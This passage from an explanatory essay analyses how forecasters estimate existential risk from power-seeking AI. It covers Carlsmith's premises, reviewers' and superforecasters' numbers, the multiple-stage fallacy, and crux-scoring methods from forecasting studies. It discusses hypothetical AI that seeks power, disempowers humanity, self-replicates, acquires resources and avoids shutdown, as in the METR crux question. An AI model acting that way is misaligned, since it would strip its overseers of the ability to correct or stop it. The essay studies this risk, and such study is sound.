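| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

(Since these values do give about 5%, the AMTAIR chapter whose list multiplied to 6.4% must have a wrong premise, not a wrong total.)

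The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast, and he invites readers to replace it with theirs. On the second premise, he leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialized systems will do most of the work, without anything that plans and understands power in the relevant way. He is most torn about the third. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but the premise only concerns the circumstances the system would actually meet, including monitoring and limits on its capabilities. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might prevent much of it, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless the system hides them.

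For the fourth premise, he thinks that smaller failures would probably come first as warnings, and that companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, but less responsible companies may take the risk anyway and put pressure on the rest. The fifth has a lower probability because a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of the loss of all human control. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

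Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as very tentative. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The inputs don't have to be extreme to produce a range this wide, since six premises at 46% each give about 1% and six at 86% give about 40%.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new values for the premises. Doubling the original product could mean raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 80%, and these would be very different changes of mind. It is therefore harder for a critic to locate a disagreement with the revised estimate than with the original.

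### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report. Carlsmith published twelve of them, with a table of the reviewers' probabilities, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The reviewers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. Soares explained his numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, to forecast the same premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

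| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Superforecasters (medians) | Thorstad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 85% | 65% | 55% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 90% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 95% | 65% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
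| 6. Existential catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 98% |
| Product | 69% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters put the chance that the first three premises all hold at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But given those three premises, their medians imply a 0.5% chance that the rest hold, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Under the logarithmic accounting from the first section, premise 5 accounts for 65% of the gap between the two products, premise 4 for 30%, and premise 6 for 27%. These shares total more than 100% because the first three premises reduce the gap.

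Premise 5 also accounts for a third of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, and premise 3 for nearly as much. Between Carlsmith and Thorstad, premise 3 accounts for almost half of the gap and premise 5 for about 35%.

Much of the dispute over premise 5 is about warnings. Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so AI progress might skip that stage. If a warning did come, he expects society to waste it, as he thinks it wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Research that makes viruses more dangerous continued, although its benefits were dubious and only a handful of academics defended it.

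Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions after the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it too unlikely. So they could agree about how governments would respond to a survivable disaster and still disagree about whether one will happen.

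Premise 5 is also one of the vaguest. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, one reviewer found it hard to give a probability because it wasn't clear what "permanent disempowerment" covers. Extinction obviously counts, as does a government of AI systems that imprisons people. But the reviewer could see a case for either answer about a world dominated by software copies of human minds, like the one in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the copies count as human and on how intentional the transition was. He considers it an edge case if people gave up power through a series of voluntary trades but most of them, on reflection, wouldn't have wanted the result. Some of the difference between Soares's 95% and the superforecasters' 5% could come from people imagining different outcomes.

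Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and gives this as a reason not to defer to forecasters about it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

Thorstad assigns premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, in line with his doubts about *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to support this claim. These challenges may be right, but it is much easier to show that a theorem doesn't establish a claim than to show that the claim has only a 0.1% chance of being true.

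A commenter under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggested that people should perhaps be more hesitant to give the steps of a chain very low probabilities than very high ones. The arithmetic supports this. If Thorstad moved from 0.1% to 1%, his final probability would rise tenfold, whereas moving a step from 99.9% to 99% would lower the final probability by less than 1%. A single very low value can make the final probability very low, so it needs better evidence than the others.

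When the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six premises are true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. One possible reason is that the product of medians can differ from the median of products. For example, if one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%, the median for each premise is 10%. Those medians multiply to 1%, but the median of the three forecasters' own products is 9%. Another possibility is that people reach lower numbers when they build up an estimate from parts. Good Judgment asked about this directly in its survey because it was already the main objection to Carlsmith's method.

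### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is breaking a claim into many steps that must all be true, giving each step a moderate probability, and concluding from the small product that the claim is unlikely. Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% mostly results from this fallacy. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain, they will give each step a probability of around 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will get a probability of about 1 in 2^*n*. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about.

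The product can understate the risk because it only covers futures in which every premise holds, leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and in his replies to Soares he doubted that they made up close to half of the danger. If they did make up half, his 5% would become 10%, so missing routes alone can't explain the gap between him and Soares unless he is badly wrong about them.

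The more serious problem is failing to update on earlier steps. Soares argues that when the first two stages of a surprising prediction come true, whatever caused them is probably still at work, so the later stages should become much more likely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination. If Trump was a very effective campaigner, surviving the early stages was evidence that he would survive the later ones.

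Soares's estimates are some direct evidence that longer chains produce lower estimates. He gave the premises in a three-premise version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for a six-premise version multiply to 69%. He expected the drop, but this did not prevent it. The evidence is weak because it rests on one person's rough numbers.

Carlsmith's numbers don't show the same pattern. His appendix gives the three-premise version 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is slightly lower than the 5.1% from six premises, even though the shorter version covers more futures and so can't be less likely. Rounding explains the discrepancy. If he had been drifting toward 50% on every premise, the shorter version would have been closer to 12.5%. But he was already used to the six premises and was trying to make the two versions agree, so this result doesn't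 rule out such a drift.

He also rewrote the argument in terms of how things could go well, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this changes nothing, because humanity is still safe if *any* one of the premises fails, so moderate uncertainty about each step raises the estimated chance of safety. A real test would be to describe survival as requiring several things to go right. For instance, we might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Soares illustrated this with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

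Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. Even a 30% chance of survival when at least one is missing would raise the total to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Soares's chain for survival has the same weakness as a chain for catastrophe, because it treats the outcome as certain in every future outside the chain.

Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He wrote in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many conditions it depends on. He thinks the case for catastrophe has at least two parts, that AI arrives and that everyone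 dies as a result, and that three premises are close to the minimum.

Where several premises depend on a common cause, he would make that cause a separate premise, such as a very fast rise in capabilities or general incompetence in society's response. But he didn't see why the difficulty of alignment should have much to do with when AI arrives or how well institutions work. He was more sympathetic to Soares on premises 4 and 5, and considered revising premise 5 because a world with trillion-dollar failures may already be well on the way to disempowerment.

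Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain is valid however many steps there are, but each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. These conditional probabilities are difficult to estimate because you have to imagine what you would believe after a series of events you may consider unlikely.

### What happens when the steps share a cause

The easy and hard worlds in the first section showed this error, but it can be much larger. Suppose one of two equally likely worlds is real. Each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening in the careless world and a 10% chance in the careful one. Within either world, the steps are independent.

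The chance of all three steps is 0.9³ = 72.9% in the careless world and 0.1³ = 0.1% in the careful one, which averages to 36.5%. Someone who considers each step separately will give each one 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, and multiplying those three estimates gives 12.5%, just over a third of the correct figure.

The 50% is correct for the first step. For the other two, the analyst has to use what the previous steps reveal about the world:

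| Step | Chance of being in the careless world, given the earlier steps | Correct probability of this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 82% |
| Third | 98.8% | 89% |

The correct probabilities multiply to 36.5%. If the first step has happened, the chance of being in the careless world is 90%, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

The error grows with the length of the chain. With six steps instead of three, multiplying the separate estimates gives 1.6%, while the correct answer is 26.6%, about 17 times as high. The 1-in-2^*n* pattern could therefore hide a serious risk. The right conditional probabilities give the right answer for any number of steps, so the length of the chain doesn't itself cause the error.

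Carlsmith did some of this updating, giving premise 4 a probability of 65% partly because premises 2 and 3 imply that tempting but misaligned systems probably exist. It is unclear whether he updated enough. His last three probabilities are 65%, 40% and 95%, while Soares's are 95%, 95% and 100%, roughly what you would expect from someone who thinks that a world in which the first three premises hold is almost certainly the careless one.

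People asked for conditional probabilities may just repeat their unconditional ones. It is probably better to name the suspected common cause, estimate the whole chain once with it and once without it, and average the two results, weighted by how likely the cause is. In the example, this means estimating how likely the careless world is and finding 72.9% and 0.1% separately, which is much easier than working out the conditional probabilities of 82% and 89% in your head.

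### Distributions in place of single numbers

Alex Bates, who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, used the same kind of chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) to argue that the risk is lower than most experts think. He replaced the single value for each step with a distribution. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude.

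The three-step example can show where such a result comes from. Each step still has a 50% chance of being a 90% step and a 50% chance of being a 10% step, but now these are three separate questions with no common cause. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Combination | Number out of eight | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three steps at 90% | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two at 90%, one at 10% | 3 | 8.1% |
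| One at 90%, two at 10% | 3 | 0.9% |
| All three at 10% | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as when each step was simply 50%. This is always true for independent quantities, because the mean of a product is then equal to the product of the means. For two steps X and Y the full rule is

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. A wider spread in X or Y makes no difference to the mean of the product unless it changes one of these terms.

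The spread does change the median. Half of the combinations have a risk below 1%, although the mean is 12.5%. One low factor is enough to make the product low, so most combinations end up well below the mean. Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is therefore compatible with a mean as high as the one from Carlsmith's single values. Bates's distributions show that the point estimates left out a large chance of a much lower risk and a small chance of a much higher one, but they don't show that any of the estimates was too high.

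The 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of probabilities, and convert the result back into a probability. For the eight combinations above, it gives 3.2%. In the discussion under *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one reader asked whether anything justifies forming a probability by taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another answered that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though with exceptions.

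There is room for argument about how to combine different answers from people who have looked at the same evidence, but not about how to calculate the risk when one person is unsure which of eight worlds is real. In that case, the probability of catastrophe is the sum of each world's probability multiplied by its risk, which is the ordinary mean. If the situation in the example were repeated a thousand times, catastrophe would follow about 125 times, not 32.

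Bates's case is stronger if the distributions represent disagreement among experts, but then the answer depends heavily on which experts you ask. The mean of the verdicts from the four individuals in the earlier table is 19.4%, but it falls to 2.9% without Soares, the most pessimistic. The geometric mean of their odds is about 0.6%, but it rises to 14% without Thorstad, the most optimistic.

A simulation that picks each step independently at random from these four people's answers also mixes their views, combining Soares's confidence about one premise with Thorstad's doubts about another. This lowers the mean risk from 19.4% to 5.5%, because people who give a high probability to one premise tend to give high probabilities to the others. In the discussion of MTAIR, mixing the two experts' answers raised the risk instead.

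Critics also objected that the essay varied the numbers but kept a single structure, when other structures would probably give a higher estimate of risk. Bates agreed that structure mattered but doubted that changing it would always raise the estimate. In a follow-up essay, he allowed alignment and catastrophe to happen in either order, and the estimate fell by about a third. The possibility that the whole model is wrong matters much more than a change in either direction.

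### Which average a decision needs

The mean is the right number for someone who has to act now. If a project's failure would be 19 times as bad as its success would be good, its break-even risk, calculated as in the first section, is 5%. Someone who used the median of the eight combinations above would see a risk of around 1% to 8% and might well go ahead. But the mean risk is 12.5%, so the expected result of going ahead is clearly negative. Nearly three quarters of that mean comes from the one combination in eight where the risk is 72.9%.

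The best reason to be suspicious of the mean is that it depends mostly on the worst cases, which usually have the least evidence. If the chance of the worst combination were 1 in 80 instead of 1 in 8, and the other chances were scaled up so that the total stayed the same, the mean would fall to about 4.7% and going ahead would be slightly better than holding back. The median would hardly change. Anyone who relies on the mean therefore has to examine the pessimistic inputs especially carefully.

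The rest of the distribution matters when there is time to investigate first. In the same example, someone who could find out which combination is real would learn half the time that the risk is below 1%, and could then go ahead safely. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which is good advice even for someone who rejects the 1.6%. The advice assumes that researchers can tell the two kinds of world apart before anyone has to decide.

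## Measuring how much a question would change minds

Research can settle a dispute about AI risk only if it answers a question that would change somebody's estimate. People often call such a question a crux without saying how much it would change their estimate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, replaces this loose idea with two scores. The *value of information* (VOI) is how much learning the answer is expected to change one person's belief. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much it is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

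Both scores need an ultimate question, U, and a candidate crux, C. In this study, U was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and most cruxes were events that might happen by 2030.

### Value of information

VOI is based on the *log score*, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. Someone who puts catastrophe at 25% will score log 0.25 = −0.602 if it happens and log 0.75 = −0.125 if it doesn't (in base 10). By their own estimate, they should expect 0.25 × −0.602 + 0.75 × −0.125 = −0.244. VOI is how much they would expect this score to improve if they knew the answer to C:

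VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a new probability *q* has moved from an old one, *p*. It is zero if nothing has changed. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, one for a participant who is concerned about AI and one for a skeptic:

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
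| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| D if it happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| D if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible VOI | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

A person's two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, must average to their current estimate. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%, and the skeptic's figures average to 1%.

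The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. It would raise the expected log score to zero, so the highest possible VOI for the concerned participant is 0.244. This maximum is the *entropy* of their estimate, a standard measure of uncertainty, and VOI is the expected reduction in it. The crux in the example would therefore remove about a twentieth of this person's uncertainty. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the median participant's best question scored 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics.

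The percentage is usually more informative than the raw VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But D is almost nine times as large for the second change as for the first. Dividing by the maximum produces the order they wanted, giving 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second.

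In decision analysis, "value of information" normally means how much better a person's decisions would be if they knew the answer to a question. The measure here covers only changes in belief. Suppose the break-even risk for some AI project is 2%. The skeptic in the table would learn something useful, because an estimate of 3.37% would turn them against the project. The concerned participant would oppose it at 6.2%, 25% or 29.7%, so the answer wouldn't affect what they want to do.

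### Why a red flag can score low

Rosenberg and colleagues use "red flag" for an event that would make someone much more worried, however unlikely it is. One of their red flags for skeptics was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion in damage, and the second, within three years, would have to be at least ten times as bad. If both happened, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. The median skeptic gave the two disasters only a 0.25% chance, however, and the question scored 0.01% of the maximum for that group.

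VOI weights each change of mind by its probability, so a large but unlikely change can count for less than a modest one. A question about a one-in-a-thousand event that would raise the estimate of the skeptic in the table from 1% to 50% would score 2.9%. The crux in the table scores 9.5%, although it would raise their estimate only to 3.37%.

Very confident people also can't expect to change their minds much. Someone who gives an outcome a 0.1% probability can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will end up above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%.

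A low VOI is a good reason not to wait for a red flag. Monitoring for one is still worthwhile if it takes few resources and the event would call for an emergency response, even when nobody expects to see anything.

### Value of discrimination

To measure the disagreement between two people with estimates *a* and *b*, Rosenberg and colleagues add D(a, b) and D(b, a). These are what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's view, if the other is right. VOD is the expected fall in this total:

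VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C happens + P(not C) × disagreement if it doesn't]

Two people will usually give different values for P(C), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A question is a *convergent crux* if its VOD is positive, meaning it should bring the two people closer together, and a *divergent crux* if its VOD is negative, meaning it should push them apart. The percent of maximum is the share of the current disagreement that the question is expected to remove.

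In one of the report's examples, Alice puts AI doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. They agree that doom is 60% likely if AGI arrives, but Alice is 99% sure it will and Bob is 99% sure it won't. Their disagreement starts at 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't, since Alice would then stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%. The geometric mean of their odds on AGI is even, so the two outcomes get equal weight and the expected disagreement is about 0.77. The VOD is 0.52, or 40% of the maximum.

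### The METR question

The best convergent crux in the study was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, then called ARC Evals) tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. A yes requires a demonstration in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. It is still unclear what counts as avoiding shutdown. Starting a new copy on a rented server might be enough, or the model might have to break into a secured computing cluster, which is much harder.

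The researchers calculated the VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the estimates of the median pair, under the aliases that the report gives them:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
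| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined chance of a yes is 22.17%, and the question is expected to remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points. They seem to have taken 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage comes from the logarithmic measure and doesn't apply to a gap in points. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.67 points, an expected reduction of about 1 point rather than 1.2.

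Blake and Yael would converge only if the answer is no. A yes would widen the gap to 30 points, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake, raising their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a yes only a 1% chance, so their reaction adds little to the expected convergence.

The result also depends on whose probability you use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. This has to be roughly true for any question that barely affects the skeptic, because nobody can consistently expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, because Blake believes that METR will probably find nothing and that Yael will then be reassured.

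The most divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe had halved. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would revise that risk estimate to 15% if it happened and 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change that estimate either way. Because Claire thinks the event is less likely than Riley does, their combined probability for it is below Riley's, and the gap between their risk estimates is expected to grow from 30 points to about 33.

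A divergent crux can still be well worth investigating. The one about alignment researchers had the highest VOI of the 2030 questions for the concerned group. VOD is the right score for someone who wants a debate to end in agreement, but people can come to agree more without their beliefs becoming more accurate.

### How the researchers found candidates

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, many of them in video calls where a skeptic and a concerned participant summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might divide them. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, producing 33 "flash" questions in all. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each question in a more rigorous set of four, which covered METR's findings, escalating AI disasters, US regulation,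 and whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

For each question, participants estimated P(C) and P(U|C). The researchers worked out the remaining probability themselves:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

This saves time but can magnify small errors when the event is likely. If someone puts catastrophe (U) at 25% and the event (C) at 80%, an answer of 27% for P(U|C) implies 17% for P(U|not C), while an answer of 29% implies 9%. The researchers also dropped 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

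The table shows how some of the questions scored. All figures are medians, as percentages of the maximum, and the deadline is 2030 unless stated otherwise.

| Question | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds the three capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
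| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| World economy grows over 15% in one year by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

A VOI score of zero may only mean that the question was badly worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power regardless of their goals. But a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this scored zero in both groups, and one participant remarked that such a demonstration isn't very difficult. A median score of zero can also hide a minority who would change their minds. If five of a group's eleven members would change their minds completely and the other six not at all, the median is zero.

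### Conditional Trees

Another project at the institute tested whether interviews with experts would produce better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate. The 10% could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree, so an interviewee could suppose that one development had happened and then name what would matter next.

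The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk. For comparison, the same forecasters rated the AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison had a higher VOI than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those with deadlines between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

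The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and an ineffectual response, scored a mean of 6.34% of the maximum. The second best, at 3.55%, was about AI systems taking away people's rights or property by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best platform question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, scored only 0.28%.

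The comparison shows that popular questions are a poor guide to extinction risk. It is weaker evidence for interviews, because the platforms never tried to collect questions informative about extinction. A fairer test would compare the interviews to a simpler method with the same aim, such as asking forecasters to write down their own cruxes. The scores are also means over eight people, so one forecaster at about 51% and seven at zero would produce the top score of 6.34%.

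The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggest that language models or a paid crowd could help generate and filter the questions.

### What the scores depend on

Every score relies on people predicting how they would respond to future evidence, and they may be bad at this. Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But during the two-month project, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, a much larger change than those predicted for most of the cruxes.

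Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. The METR question appeared in both formats with almost the same wording, and the concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the longer one. The group's median risk of catastrophe if escalating disasters happened fell from 37% to 17%, so the disasters went from raising the group's estimate of the risk to lowering it. Even with an hour to think, one concerned participant said 90% and another said 6%.

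Two people may give different answers to a question because they imagine different events. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person might picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic might picture a laboratory result that only technically counts. They could appear to disagree even if they would respond the same way to either event.

Like MTAIR's arrows, the conditional estimates don't separate causes from evidence. A participant who doesn't think strict AI regulation would be harmful might still become more worried if the US passed it, because its passage would suggest that something alarming had happened.

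The choice of deadline can matter more than the choice of question. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a dangerous world, in which catastrophe is 50% likely, and a 50% chance to a safe one, in which it can't happen. A warning sign appears only in the dangerous world, where it has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2070. A question about the sign scores 2.9% of the maximum with a 2030 deadline and 20% with a 2070 deadline. The sign's absence by 2070 would be strong evidence of safety, but its absence by 2030 would be very weak evidence. This may partly explain why the question about economic growth by 2070 scored so much higher for the concerned group than any of the 2030 questions. However, an answer in 2070 will come too late for most of the decisions it could inform.

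The groups were small enough for chance to affect the rankings. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of eleven from each group's participants, the concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top almost every time. Most of the skeptics' ranking was noise, although their top question, about superforecasters, beat each of the others in about 75% of samples.

The researchers scored each question separately and didn't ask how people would respond to several answers at once. The scores can't be added up, because many of the events would probably happen together. For example, if METR finds dangerous capabilities, an AI is also more likely to write and release a better AI without permission, so news of the second event would add less than its score suggests.

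Questions can also be worth more together than separately. For example, someone might think that catastrophe is 40% likely if exactly one of two rival countries builds advanced AI, and 10% likely if both do or neither does. Each country has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. Learning whether one country succeeded leaves this person's estimate at 25% either way, so each question has a VOI of zero on its own. Learning both answers moves the estimate to either 40% or 10%, which gives a VOI of 11% of the maximum. Filtering out questions that have no value individually would therefore discard both.

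## What forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations found

The 22 people who scored those cruxes took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's second attempt to find out why experts and skilled forecasters disagree about AI. In the first, a 2022 tournament, the two groups had money at stake and about four months to persuade each other, but their views hardly converged.

### The 2022 tournament

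In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast how likely AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and other dangers were to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risks in general.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist and lead author of the results, explains that people who debate policy on these risks rely on forecasts but rarely state them. The organizers wanted to record the starting beliefs of both superforecasters and experts, even if both groups turned out to be wrong.

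The forecasters competed in teams for money. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so forecasters had a reason to share good arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good estimates that both groups accepted. But nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so a prize for accuracy gives no direct reward for being right about extinction.

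The first and last rows of the table are the medians for AI, and the middle row is the last row divided by the first. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The shares use the logarithmic accounting from the first section.

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 84% |
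| Extinction, given a catastrophe | 25% | 18% | 1.4 | 16% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 100% |

The two groups roughly agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone if one happened. This comparison is approximate, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of each person's own ratio. Almost all of the gap between the groups is about whether there will be a catastrophe. They also often agreed about near-term AI developments.

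Karger et al. (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks* that the tournament's largest disagreement was about AI. Participants had an incentive to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts, so the organizers were puzzled that their views had not converged.

Readers and participants suggested reasons. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI and didn't have enough time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Another said the teams wrote fewer comments as the months went by.

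Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that the tournament's superforecasters gave very different estimates from Samotsvety, another forecasting group. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about it, but cautioned that the two groups had answered differently worded questions.

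### The design of the 2023 collaboration

The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 was partly a response to these complaints. It was much smaller than the tournament, dealt only with AI, and took far more of each participant's time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had given good reasons for their estimates, and seemed easy to work with.

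The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find these participants, the organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely.

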